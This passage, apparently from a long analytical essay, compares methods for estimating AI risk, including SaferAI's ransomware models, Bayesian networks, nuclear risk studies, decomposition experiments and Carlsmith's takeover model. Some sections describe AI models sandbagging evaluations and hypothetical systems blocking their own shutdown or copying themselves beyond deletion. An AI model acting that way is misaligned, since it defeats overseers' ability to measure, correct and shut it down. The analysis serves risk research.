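| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 | $38 million to $256 million |
| Damage per success | $0.35 million | $0.8 million | $1.9 million | $45 million to $243 million |
| Chance of running malicious software | 20% | 50% | 90% | $41 million to $184 million |

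The number of groups matters most. Better police intelligence might help pin down this part of the baseline, but more thorough testing of AI models would not. The modellers started with about 700 affiliates, the individuals and gangs that rent ransomware from larger operators. They narrowed these down by the affiliates' size, the size of the companies they attack, whether they both steal and encrypt data, and how they get in. Someone with better data on any of these can directly correct the estimate of 10 groups.

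Readers can also find mistakes that they couldn't have found if the modellers had published only the $102 million figure. The modellers chose 200 attempts a year after comparing three estimates. The first, 150, was based on how much work ten people can do. The other two, 350 and 400, were worked out backwards from how many successes such groups seem to have, or would need to stay motivated. Both assume that about one attempt in ten succeeds, but the model's own steps give 6.4%. At that rate, they become roughly 550 and 625, above the modellers' high end of 500. The modellers put more weight on the first estimate, so 200 may still be reasonable.

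Writing the numbers down also makes one of SaferAI's shortcuts look less safe. To save time, SaferAI doesn't ask experts how AI would affect steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time, since their success rates can't rise much. Four of the nine steps in the ransomware model are in this group. If AI made all four certain to succeed, the expected loss would rise by 71%.

Murray and colleagues ran a small test of whether a reviewer would catch bad numbers. They altered three of the twelve probabilities in a model, rewrote the reasons to match, and sent the model to a cybersecurity expert with a warning that some values might be false. He objected to all three. They had raised one from 50% to 85%, and he thought the figures were "probably a little high" and suggested 60%. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because there was only one reviewer and he knew to look for errors. The published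 log covers only the altered values, so we can't tell whether he also objected to genuine ones.

Comparing the models with events would be a harder test. SaferAI wants to register predictions before other researchers run trials of how much AI helps attackers. It also says one of its models predicts that ransomware attacks per group will rise sharply once AI systems can solve all of BountyBench, enough for security firms to notice. If no such rise comes, that will count against the model, but a rise might have a cause other than AI, because criminals' methods are changing at the same time as the AI systems available to them.

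### Two other designs

Jackson and colleagues compare SaferAI's approach with a proposal to set risk thresholds using a Bayesian network. SaferAI also draws its models as Bayesian networks, but it fills in only the probabilities needed to calculate the chance that a whole attack succeeds. Its networks therefore can't show, for example, how success at one step changes the chance of success at another. A fuller network can, which helps in deciding which test result should count as a warning.

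In the phishing scenario, with a released AI model equally likely to be strong or weak, the risk of a blackout was 0.64%. Suppose a strong model passes a hacking test 90% of the time and a weak one passes 20% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is strong rises from 50% to 82%, because 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.10) = 0.82. Stealing passwords and reaching the grid are both more likely with a strong model, so the risk of a blackout rises to 1.03%. If the model fails, the risk drops to 0.16%. A regulator willing to accept a risk of up to 1% could therefore require extra safeguards for any model that passes the test.

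The network makes explicit how one piece of evidence should change several steps, but it needs many more numbers. A step that depends on three yes-or-no variables needs eight probabilities, and one that depends on ten needs 1,024. The regulator also can't use the network to determine how much risk to accept. Jackson and colleagues trace part of the debate about thresholds to the treaties on chemical and biological weapons, which prohibit certain risks outright instead of managing them.

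Probabilistic risk assessment for AI, a framework by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues, starts from the AI system instead of a chosen attack. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, assessors work through a list covering what the system can do, what it knows about, what its tools and access let it affect, and which parts of society it could harm. They consider how the system could cause harm by being good at something or by being bad at it. They then trace paths forward from the system to possible harms and backward from the harms to the system.

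The framework uses simpler arithmetic than SaferAI's. According to Murray and colleagues, it multiplies the chance that a capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it exists, and the chance that misuse leads to harm. Assessors write down their assumptions and place likelihood and severity in bands that span orders of magnitude. A risk could double without leaving its band, so the result is less useful for judging small improvements.

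Its advantage is an explicit search for dangers. Readers can see which aspects the assessors examined and look for gaps, whereas SaferAI's readers see only the nine selected scenarios and the general principles behind the selection. Murray and colleagues object that such a systematic search can turn up an overwhelming number of scenarios. Their own method is more explicit about money and AI's contribution, because it ties each change in expected loss to a parameter and a test score.

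### The nuclear precedent

Advocates often cite the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as evidence that risk estimates can be worth publishing before they are reliable. US regulators had long argued that reactors were safe because physical barriers would contain even the worst accident. In 1966, experts recognised that a meltdown in a large reactor could breach those barriers. Regulators then had to argue that such an accident was possible but very unlikely, and they had no record of meltdowns in large commercial reactors from which to calculate a rate.

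The study got round this by breaking the accident into events that were easier to observe. Its event trees started from faults such as a leak of cooling water or a loss of power, and its fault trees traced the failure of each safety system to broken parts and human errors. Pumps and valves fail often enough to leave records, so the researchers could use those records to estimate the chance of a meltdown even though nobody had seen one.

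The 1975 Reactor Safety Study found that much of the risk from nuclear reactors came from seemingly minor faults rather than the dramatic failures on which regulators had concentrated. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania followed this pattern. A valve stuck open, cooling water escaped, and the operators misunderstood what was happening until part of the core had melted.

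In 1978, a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the Reactor Safety Study greatly understated its uncertainty, and that nobody could tell whether its accident probabilities were too high or too low. But the group thought the method of event and fault trees was sound, and wanted regulators to use it more. In January 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its support for the study's summary and stopped treating its overall risk figure as reliable. The accident at Three Mile Island two months later revived interest in the method.

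The criticism changed how the Commission handled uncertainty. For a study of five plants completed in 1990, it used formal expert panels to estimate the uncertainty in the main inputs. Probabilistic assessment is now central to nuclear regulation, which uses a benchmark of less than one case of core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation.

This history supports the claim that people can learn something useful from a model's structure even when its total is unreliable. It provides less evidence that the method will work as well for AI. Jackson and colleagues note that the classical method assumes engineers can identify most ways of failing in advance, which is a poor fit for AI systems that people use for almost anything. Criminals can also change their plans when a defence improves, which the parts of a reactor can't do, and an AI system trying to escape control might do the same.

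### Steps that succeed or fail together

Treating steps as independent lowered the answer in the phishing and bowtie models, and critics of multiplying steps can point to much larger errors. If an attack has five steps and each succeeds half the time, the chance that all five succeed is about 3% if the steps are independent. The chance is 50% if the steps always succeed or fail together, because an attacker is skilled enough either for all of them or for none. An error of that size would matter more than most disagreements about individual parameters.

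SaferAI replies that the product rule stays exact if the entries are conditional, like the corrected 8% in the phishing model. If the five steps succeed or fail together, the first entry should be 50% and the other four 100%, which multiply to 50%. Murray and colleagues therefore ask experts to assume that the attacker has succeeded at the previous step. They also estimate many of the steps from the same benchmark, so a more capable AI model can raise several estimates together.

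This answers the objection only if the estimates really are conditional. The reasons given for the 50% chance of running malicious software include how common certain detection tools are among companies in general. But by that stage, the attackers are already inside a company that left a known flaw unrepaired. Such a company is probably less likely than average to have good detection, so the correct figure could be well above 50%.

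The product rule also doesn't account for links between the main parameters. For example, more criminals will attempt an attack if it succeeds more often, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they don't measure this. They could add a shared cause, such as the attackers' skill, or use statistical tools that make two parameters rise and fall together. Either would require experts to estimate more quantities, and poor estimates could do more harm than good.

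The most serious shared cause may lie in the tests. Evaluators may fail to draw out everything an AI system can do, or the system may deliberately perform badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Either would make every parameter that depends on a test score too low at once. Murray and colleagues expect that the probability of this would outweigh every other parameter if they added it to their models.

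### Attacks that nobody modelled

The ransomware model covers about 10 of the 700 affiliates it starts from. SaferAI gave up breadth because it found that it had to describe scenarios in great detail before anyone could estimate them credibly. It also favors attacks that have happened before, so it is less likely to model new ones, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving cars. Bayesian networks often include a "leak" term, a small probability that the event happens by some route missing from the diagram. SaferAI sets this to zero for simplicity.

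For these reasons, the combined loss from the nine scenarios may understate the total. Rare disasters push the true figure higher still. SaferAI asks experts how unsure they are about average damage, which tends to miss the occasional enormous loss, and it recommends modelling such losses separately. Other simplifications raise the estimate, because the models assume that criminals have unrestricted use of the AI system and that defenders don't improve their defences in response. The combined loss is therefore not strictly a lower or upper bound on the total.

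Murray and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold in proportion when the modelled scenarios cover only part of the risk. To use invented figures, if a regulator would tolerate $10 billion a year in extra losses, and the modelled scenarios represent a tenth of the risk, the limit for those scenarios is $1 billion a year. But someone has to estimate that fraction, which requires a judgement about all the attacks that nobody has modelled. The estimate may be no better founded than a holistic estimate of the whole risk.

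Advocates can fairly answer that unwritten estimates also have gaps, which are harder to find. If an analyst estimates 6% without having considered self-driving cars, nobody else can tell. A reader of SaferAI's list can see that self-driving cars are missing and propose adding them as a tenth scenario.

### Asking for the total directly

When SaferAI presented its method online, one commenter asked why it didn't describe a new AI model to cybersecurity experts and ask how much damage they expected it to cause in a year. The commenter thought this would probably be more accurate, because experts could allow for responses that a fixed formula leaves out. More criminals may take up a profitable type of attack, companies may spend more on defence as their losses grow, and governments may step in if the damage becomes extreme. Leaving out one of these could cause a larger error than getting any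 single parameter wrong.

SaferAI replied that the experts in its workshops found narrow questions easier to reason about and reached consensus on them more easily. It mentioned three studies from 1988 to 1996 that a standard textbook cites in favour of decomposition, but accepted that they were old and might not apply to this kind of model. It also conceded that combining the answers might lose any accuracy gained by asking narrow questions. Its stronger argument was that a total on its own doesn't show where the risk comes from, so it is little help in choosing between countermeasures.

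The commenter didn't think easier consensus was a good reason. If experts agree about every narrow question but disagree about the total, they must disagree with the structure, which the organisers chose for them. Combining their agreed answers using that structure would hide how uncertain they are. SaferAI answered that experts who give different totals may be picturing different attacks. Narrow questions get everyone to consider the same scenario, so any remaining differences are more likely to be real.

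The commenter has the stronger argument on accuracy, since SaferAI hasn't tested whether its models are more accurate than a direct estimate of the total. But SaferAI is right that other people can do little with a bare total. An expert might accept every entry in the ransomware model and still think $102 million is far too low, because each successful group would attract imitators. She couldn't record that objection in the model, and her answer to a direct question about the total would show that she disagreed but not why.

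SaferAI said it would like to collect both kinds of estimate and use the direct ones to find where its models are unrealistic, but had lacked the time and the money to pay experts. A single extra question should add little work to a process that can already take each expert a month of part-time work. It would be best to ask it first, before the experts see the model's numbers. If their direct answers averaged $300 million against the model's $102 million, the modellers would have good reason to look for a missing factor, and could start by asking the experts about imitators.

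## The case that a written model can hide disagreement

Two experts fill in the same risk model, and each enters 0.3 for the step "humans lose control of the system." The first means an outage of about an hour, during which the operators can't stop the system, while the second means that nobody ever regains control. They then estimate the chance of a catastrophe, given that humans have lost control. The first expert says 1%, because most outages end harmlessly, and the second says 80%.

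The two experts may disagree about how likely a permanent loss of control is, even though the likelihood of a loss of control is the one step where their numbers match. Both might accept that an hour's outage rarely leads to a catastrophe and that a permanent loss usually does. Yet anyone comparing their forms would conclude that they agree about how likely a loss of control is and disagree about how dangerous it would be. Averaging their answers at each step gives a total of 12%, which lies between the experts' own totals of 0.3% and 24% but isn't the probability of anything either of them had in mind.

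People with tacit threat models also misunderstand each other. But a shared diagram suggests that the experts agree about the path to harm, whereas nobody would infer that from two bare numbers. Once a panel has accepted the steps and the wording, a facilitator has less reason to ask what each member meant by them. The diagram can then hide disagreement in at least three ways: the wording of a quantity may allow two readings, one step may cover several routes, or the experts may think in concepts that don't fit a single diagram.

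### A ransom with two meanings

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) reran SaferAI's ransomware study with AI language models in place of the human experts. They used two panels of five simulated experts, one run on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and the other on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. One question asked for the average ransom across all successful attacks. According to the briefing sheet, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay $550,000 on average. An expert could therefore start from $550,000 or, counting victims who pay nothing, from 30% × $550,000 = $165,000.

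The human panel used the $550,000 reading, which Lorenz and Fritz treat as correct, although the wording of the question arguably favours the other. Four of the five simulated experts in each panel started from $165,000. With the weakest AI assistance the study considered, the simulated panels' median answers were $180,000 and $175,000, compared with $550,000 for the human panel. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question to specify victims who pay, all ten simulated experts started within 6% of $550,000.

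A mistake like this can affect other parts of a model. If an expert's ransom estimate already includes the 30% chance that the victim pays, and another step applies that chance again, the expected ransom falls from $165,000 to $49,500.

Delphi rounds are meant to let experts learn from one another, but the second round in the Opus panel made a misunderstanding look like growing agreement. Only one Opus expert had used the intended reading, answering $575,000. After a summary described one estimate as notably higher than the rest, that expert cut its figure to $275,000, explaining that it had been an outlier. The new figure fits neither reading. Its counterpart in the GPT panel kept its answer and correctly guessed that some of the others were mixing the size of the ransom with the chance of payment.

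This is weak evidence about human experts. The panelists were language models, and the five in each panel were the same model with different professional backgrounds, so the four matching misreadings were not independent. The human experts in the original study had the same two figures, and their median was already $550,000 before any discussion. The ambiguity was also easy to fix, because it concerned a sum of money, everyone involved knew what a ransom was, and one extra sentence settled which amount the question meant. With that sentence added, the Opus panel's estimate in the case with the strongest AI assistance was still 1.7 times the human median, which reflects a real difference of opinion about how much AI would help.

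Advocates of written models can also cite this case, because the ambiguity was found only through the record the panelists left. The GPT experts included the multiplication by 30% in their written reasons. The Opus experts wrote only phrases such as "modest increases", so Lorenz and Fritz had to read the models' reasoning traces, the working a model produces before its answer, to find out what had happened. Human experts leave no such traces. Their written reasons in the original study averaged 234 characters, barely half the length of the Opus experts', so a similar misreading by humans could easily have gone unexplained.

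### Several routes through one step

After breaking into one computer, attackers usually need to reach others on the same network, which security specialists call lateral movement. SaferAI's ransomware model assigns this step a single probability. When nine human experts estimated how AI would change that probability, their answers varied widely. Murray and colleagues' notes on the discussion suggest this was because attackers might either exploit a software flaw or trick an employee. Even an AI model without strong skills could help trick an employee, but only a strong one could help exploit a flaw. The notes therefore call it "hard to average over this step".

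For example, suppose that trickery and attacks on software flaws each succeed 40% of the time without AI, and that everyone agrees a certain AI model would raise the success rate of trickery to 70% and leave the other unchanged. An expert who thinks 30% of attackers rely on trickery should enter 49% on the form, and one who thinks 70% do should enter 61%. A third, who expects all attackers to switch to whichever route works better, should enter 70%. The experts disagree only about which route attackers will use, and no question on the form covers that.

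Matching answers could still hide disagreement, as they did for the two analysts who both put the chance of an epidemic at 6%. For example, an expert who thinks that half of attackers use trickery, and that AI raises the success rate of trickery only to 58%, would also enter 49%.

The experts also pictured different AI models, though they had all accepted the same description, which gave only the hardest hacking task the model could solve. They disagreed about whether it would help get victims to pay. Some argued that a model good at programming tends to be good at negotiating too, because the abilities of earlier models rose together. Others replied that newer training methods can produce a model that excels at technical work but writes little better than its predecessors.

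Success can also be averaged across either groups or attacks, and the expected loss depends on the average across attacks. The notes on another step include the argument that AI might mostly help weaker groups, which would raise the average across groups. But weaker groups may carry out fewer attacks, in which case the average across attacks would rise less.

### Arguments that don't fit one diagram

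*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes an interactive version of Carlsmith's model, which readers can fill in with their own numbers. The paper firmly favours written models, and describes how a shared model helped 20 of 22 organisations, including environmental groups and oil companies, agree on a plan after a long dispute over disused oil platforms off Santa Barbara, California. Yet it reports that merging several arguments about AI into one model was "really tough". By some counts there are as many as five partly overlapping schools of thought, each focused on a different threat model, and their arguments often rest on "mutually incongruous conceptual frameworks".

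The reviews of Carlsmith's report show this happening. His model multiplies six probabilities, starting with the chance that it becomes feasible to build AI systems that make plans and understand their strategic position. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, asked other researchers to review the report and give their own numbers. The median total implied by their answers is 9.15%. But some entries are blank because the reviewers were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's way of dividing up the question, so the median leaves out some of the people who disagreed with him most fundamentally.

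One reason to reject the division is that it makes catastrophe depend on a series of things all going wrong, whereas some researchers, including Nate Soares, think survival depends on a series of things all going right. Someone with firm views on every step would get the same result by estimating the chance that each event happens or the chance that it doesn't. But the two camps list different events, and people who know little about a question tend to give probabilities near 50%, so the modeller's choice of list can determine whether their ignorance produces a low or a high estimate of risk. Someone who gives 50% to each of six steps towards catastrophe gets a 1.6% risk. If she gives 50% to each of six conditions for survival, she gets 98.4%.

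The paper reports a related problem when Carlsmith's single figures are replaced with wider and wider ranges. The median risk fell from 5% to about 0.75%, although the wider ranges reflected greater uncertainty rather than evidence of safety. The same effect appears in a model with two steps that must both happen. If each step has a 50% chance, the total risk is 25%. If each chance is instead equally likely to be 10% or 90%, the total could be 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%. The median is then 9%, but the mean is still 25%. The paper calls the apparent fall in risk an illusion because the mean is what matters for a decision.

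Participants in a workshop, described in a comment on the article, also found a problem with the model's wording. One step is the claim that safe AI systems will be much harder to build than superficially useful but dangerous ones. The participants noticed that even if this is true, someone might still build a few safe systems. To estimate the chance that a dangerous system then causes enormous damage, a respondent has to average over very different worlds. In some, safe systems are already helping with defence. In others, there have been earlier accidents and a strong response, or a dangerous system has appeared without warning. Two people can therefore accept the same step but have different worlds in mind when they answer the next one.

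They had the same difficulty with the names for advanced AI. A system that matches people on every task that takes under a minute of thought would count as "artificial general intelligence" under some definitions, but it might lack the ability to make long-term plans, which Carlsmith's model requires. A modeller who uses a forecast about such a system as an estimate for the kind in Carlsmith's model has changed the question, perhaps without noticing.

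### One number for evidence and ignorance

A middling probability estimate can come from carefully weighing plentiful evidence or from having almost none. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) argues that a single probability does not distinguish between these situations, and that this may account for some of the disagreement about AI risk.

He imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. One sixth of the die is certainly a star, two sixths are certainly not, and the other three sixths are unknown. Lohn writes this as a triplet, [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. For AI risk, the three entries are certainty that there will be a catastrophe (C), certainty that there won't be one (N) and ignorance (I), and they add up to 1. He derives three quantities from them:

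Belief = C

Plausibility = 1 − N = C + I

Probability = C ÷ (C + N)

Belief measures the evidence for the outcome, and plausibility also includes whatever the evidence hasn't ruled out. For the die, the belief in a star is 17%, the plausibility is 67% and the probability is 33%. The table applies the same formulas to four of Lohn's triplets for an AI catastrophe.

| Triplet [C, N, I] | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
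|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.25 |
| A possible sceptic: [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.0005 | 0.5005 | 0.001 |
| A possible worrier: [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] | 0.0005 | 0.9985 | 0.25 |

The first two rows would look identical in a survey, or in the box for one step of a written model. The expert in the first row claims to have no ignorance and considers the evidence three to one against a catastrophe. The expert in the second has almost no evidence either way and can rule out almost nothing. A policymaker should treat the two experts differently, if only because a single good experiment might change the second expert's mind completely.

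The last two rows show the probabilities given by two groups in an earlier study, 0.001 by the sceptical group and 0.25 by the concerned group. Despite this 250-fold gap, the groups could in principle have seen equally strong evidence for a catastrophe and disagreed only about the evidence against it and how much remains unknown. Lohn presents this only as a mathematical possibility. He thinks the arguments that persuaded each group suggest that they also differed about the evidence for a catastrophe.

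One difficulty with the triplets is that Lohn's formula for probability assumes the unknown part would divide in the same proportion as the known part. In the second row, this means extrapolating from 0.4% of the total to the other 99.6%. If an expert split the unknown part evenly instead, the same triplet would give a probability of about 0.5.

Combining experts' beliefs is harder still. Lohn considers two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's triplet is ignorance, their combined belief is 0.32. If the rest is certainty that there will be no catastrophe, their combined belief is 0.03 or 0.042, depending on which of two standard rules the analyst uses to handle the conflict between the experts. Lohn accepts that such varied results are an important shortcoming, and that experts may be no better at judging the strength of evidence than at judging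 probabilities. He advises analysts to keep asking for the probability and also to ask how strong the evidence is on each side. Modellers could easily add those two questions to each step of a written model.

The extra questions wouldn't show what an expert means by "catastrophe", an ambiguity that Lohn mentions and sets aside. His own brief contains a small example, describing the concerned group's 0.25 first as the likelihood of an "existential catastrophe" and later as the probability of extinction by 2100.

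### Rival definitions of the outcome

In *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, the last step of Carlsmith's model is that an AI system that has taken over will destroy or severely curtail humanity's potential. Suppose such a system keeps billions of people healthy and comfortable for as long as the species lasts, but never lets them make another important decision. Humanity would not have gone extinct, but most people would probably agree that its potential had been severely curtailed, which would make this an existential catastrophe under that definition.

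Most reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave this last step a probability close to 1. They may really have agreed, or they may have reached the same number for different reasons, with some expecting the AI system to kill everyone and others thinking that life under its rule would be a catastrophe by definition.

"Loss of control" has even more meanings. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), written for Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, reviews the published definitions and finds no consensus. It also looks for guidance in other industries, where the phrase can refer to a car turning away from its driver's intended path, an aircraft leaving its flight path or the loss of a radioactive source.

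*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) concentrates on two definitions of loss of control that came out of large consultations. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". In the International AI Safety Report, loss of control means that AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". The definition in a bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is much broader and covers any AI system that deviates from its designers' rules or operates beyond the scope they intended.

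The table applies the three definitions to four invented cases.

| Case | EU Code of Practice | International AI Safety Report | Hawley and Blumenthal's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot breaks one of its developer's rules in a single conversation | Arguable | No | Yes |
| An AI system blocks its own shutdown for an hour, until the operators cut the power | Yes | No | Yes |
| An AI system copies itself to computers around the world, where nobody can delete it, but does little damage | Yes | Yes | Yes |
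| Governments and companies hand their important decisions to AI systems that obey every instruction | No | Yes, if there is no clear way back | No |

The first of the two experts at the start had roughly the second case in mind, and he could cite the EU Code in support. The expert who meant a permanent loss could cite the Safety Report. The "yes" in the last case relies on a category in the Safety Report. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes this category as passive loss of control, in which people delegate decisions because they trust AI systems or face pressure from competitors.

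These differences have legal consequences. California's Senate Bill 53 lists loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers of the most advanced AI systems must report. Stix and colleagues worry that vague definitions will lead people to raise false alarms over minor events and miss early signs of serious ones. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called the term "poorly defined to date", and the study notes that a chatbot getting around a guardrail is technically a loss of control event.

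Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, think the problem is more basic, because most writers on the subject never say what control is. The paper defines it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this view, keeping control of the things people care about, such as a reliable food supply, matters most, and people might do so without directly controlling every AI system. The self-copying system in the table might then cause no important loss of control, while obedient AI systems could cause a serious one if they left most people unable to get what they need.

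Control is also relative to a person or group, and the phrase "humans lose control" doesn't specify which humans. If an electricity company's AI system faithfully follows the company's order to cut off a town, the company is in control but the town isn't.

### When better wording is enough

Advocates of written models can answer much of this by pointing out that people can repair a definition once they have written it down. Repairing the ransom question took one sentence. Lateral movement would take more work, because the modellers would have to split it into two routes and ask what share of attackers use each. The experts who entered 49% and 61% would then discover that they disagree about criminals' habits, which crime records might settle. But each split adds entries to the model, and the new steps may contain further routes.

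Stix and colleagues try to define loss of control more precisely by placing events on two scales, severity and persistence, and distinguishing three grades. A "deviation" does limited harm and is relatively easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction. If the model used these grades, the two experts at the start could give a probability for each, and their disagreement about permanent losses would become visible.

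The three grades don't cover everything. The self-copying AI system is permanent but mild, and doesn't clearly fit any of them. Stix and colleagues say the grades' boundaries aren't exact, and they exclude the gradual disempowerment of humanity because its nature is too uncertain. The repaired definition therefore leaves out the threat that some people fear most.

To judge whether a repair will work, it can help to ask whether both parties, after reading a complete and accurate history of what happened, would agree on whether the event in the model had occurred. If they would, better wording is probably enough. They would agree about any ransom or an hour-long outage. They could still disagree about a comfortable but powerless humanity, because one reader could see the ruin of humanity's potential and another a long and happy future, without either having missed a fact. Nor would the history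 settle a dispute between someone who thinks control means being able to switch AI systems off and someone who accepts Chin and colleagues' definition. The organisations that argued over the Santa Barbara platforms had conflicting interests, but they presumably agreed on what an oil platform was, which may be part of the reason a model worked so well there.

When experts dispute what a concept means, a modeller can still stipulate a meaning, such as defining loss of control to mean that no group of people is able to shut the system down for a year. Every expert can estimate the probability of that event, including those who think it has little to do with control, and their estimates will be comparable. They can then argue separately about whether it is the right event to worry about. But anyone who reports an estimate has to include the stipulated meaning. If a newspaper reports only "a 30%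 chance that humans lose control", its readers will each supply their own meaning, just as the two experts did.

Rival frameworks are the hardest to repair, because the experts disagree about which steps to write down. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* suggests building one model in which catastrophe needs several things to go wrong and another in which survival needs several things to go right, then comparing them in detail. That should show where the two camps disagree, which averaging the two totals would not. For the respondent who answered 50% to everything, the models give 1.6% and 98.4%, and averaging them just returns the 50% she put in.

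## The case for analysts' own judgement

An analyst whose view of the risk doesn't fit anyone's diagram can still make a holistic estimate, which is a single number for the overall risk, given without estimating the parts. Defenders of this approach argue that experienced people know more than they can fit into a written model, and that analysts who think independently will at least make different mistakes.

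The surgeons left out nearly three quarters of their decisions when teaching an operation, which shows how much a skilled person can fail to mention. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI, reports similar gaps. The researchers broke each argument into its premises, typically between four and seven. For 76% of the conclusions, the speaker had left at least one premise unstated. Value judgements (42.5%) and definitions (39.7%) were the premises most likely to go unstated.

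The speakers may still have been able to state those premises. The researchers filled the gaps by assuming that each argument was coherent, and an interviewer could presumably have filled them by asking. But someone who builds a risk model from an analyst's published arguments will often have to guess what she values and what she means by her terms.

Analysts can also use judgement to allow for a known gap in a written model. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of his premises to get about 5%, then said he would probably add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit the premises. He called this adjustment "especially unprincipled", but leaving it out would have meant treating those catastrophes as impossible.

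The worry about shared mistakes is easier to quantify. The phishing model left out the possibility that criminals buy stolen passwords. Suppose each analyst has a 50% chance of overlooking that route. If ten analysts think about the blackout separately, the chance that all ten overlook it is less than one in a thousand, but it rises to 50% if one analyst writes a model and the other nine adopt it without question.

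In practice, the ten analysts will have read many of the same reports, so they will tend to overlook the same things. Even if some of them think of stolen passwords, the average of their totals will include only part of the risk from that route, whereas one reader who objects to a written model could get all of it included.

### Experiments on splitting a question

Decomposition means estimating the parts of a question and combining them. Researchers can test it on quantities they already know. For *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) recruited 280 people through a university newspaper and asked them about ten quantities. They randomly assigned each person to estimate either the totals directly or parts that multiply to the total.

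The table gives the typical error as a ratio. A perfect answer scores 1, and a score of 10 means the estimate was ten times too high or too low.

| Quantity | Correct answer | Error, direct estimate | Error, split into parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
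| US bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

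Decomposition improved estimates of five of the six very large numbers, though the improvements for shoes and trousers could easily have been due to chance. Across the six, the median error fell from a factor of about 27 to about 8. MacGregor and Armstrong call this a roughly 20-fold improvement, but they subtracted the error ratios to get that figure. Dividing the medians gives a threefold improvement.

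Decomposition did more harm than good for the four smaller numbers, and it made estimates of Argentine immigration almost ten times worse. MacGregor and Armstrong found a similar pattern when they reanalysed two earlier studies. Decomposition had reduced the error in all nine problems with large, uncertain answers but made no overall difference to the other six.

They conclude that decomposition works when people find the total hard to estimate and the parts easier. It also helps if the errors in the parts aren't all in the same direction, since two parts that are each 20% too high multiply to a total 44% too high. The Argentine question met neither condition. Participants disagreed about each part as much as about the total, and their errors compounded.

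The method suits very large totals because most people have little feel for them. One of the earlier papers misprinted the number of cards sent to a Philadelphia radio station as 66.5 billion instead of 66.5 million, and later writers repeated the figure without questioning it.

The same conditions seem to matter in statistical forecasting. In *Decomposition by Causal Forces*, Armstrong, Collopy and Yokum forecast time series such as airline revenues by separating the forces that drive them. This more than halved the error for nine series that at least partly met their conditions, and had little effect on three that didn't.

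These results are encouraging for SaferAI's ransomware model, because $102 million a year is the kind of large, uncertain number that people estimate badly. They are less relevant to estimating the probability of a catastrophe. MacGregor and Armstrong expected people to have the same trouble with very small numbers as with very large ones, but didn't test any very small ones, and the 5% or 10% that many AI researchers give isn't extreme. Probably nobody knows the chance of an AI system evading its monitors any better than the chance of the whole disaster. The experiment also didn't test expert intuition, since the participants were members of the public.

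### The multiple-stage fallacy

Models of catastrophe usually multiply probabilities, and some critics think this makes the final estimates too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this error the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example, described in the Alignment Forum's *multiple stage fallacy*, is an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican nominee, gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and concluded that his overall chance was at most 2%.

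By late March, Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's figures then implied at most a 25% chance that Trump would pass the other two, while prediction markets implied 75%. The original 2% may still have been a reasonable forecast, because unlikely things do happen. Silver's clearer mistake was to give such low chances for the last two stages, because a candidate who had passed the first four would be much stronger than the one Silver had pictured in August.

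People also tend to avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%, and the resulting error grows with the number of steps. For example, suppose an event has a true probability of 60%, but an analyst never gives a step more than 80% because anything higher feels overconfident. The table shows how her estimate changes as she splits the event into more equally likely steps.

| Number of steps | Correct figure for each step | Her figure for each step | Her total |
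|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77% | 77% | 60% |
| 5 | 90% | 80% | 33% |
| 10 | 95% | 80% | 11% |
| 20 | 97% | 80% | 1% |

A sceptic can therefore make the risk look small by listing more steps, without giving any probability that looks unreasonable. Yudkowsky adds that people often treat a step as necessary when there is a way round it, as with the stolen passwords.

A recent dispute about AI turned on the same points. A blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog, reviewing Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, put the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6%. He got there by multiplying five numbers, each assuming the earlier steps had happened:

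- a 90% chance that people build superintelligent agents
- a 30% chance that ordinary training fails to align them
- a 30% chance that better methods fail too
- a 40% chance that no near miss leads people to shut the systems down
- an 80% chance that the systems can then defeat humanity.

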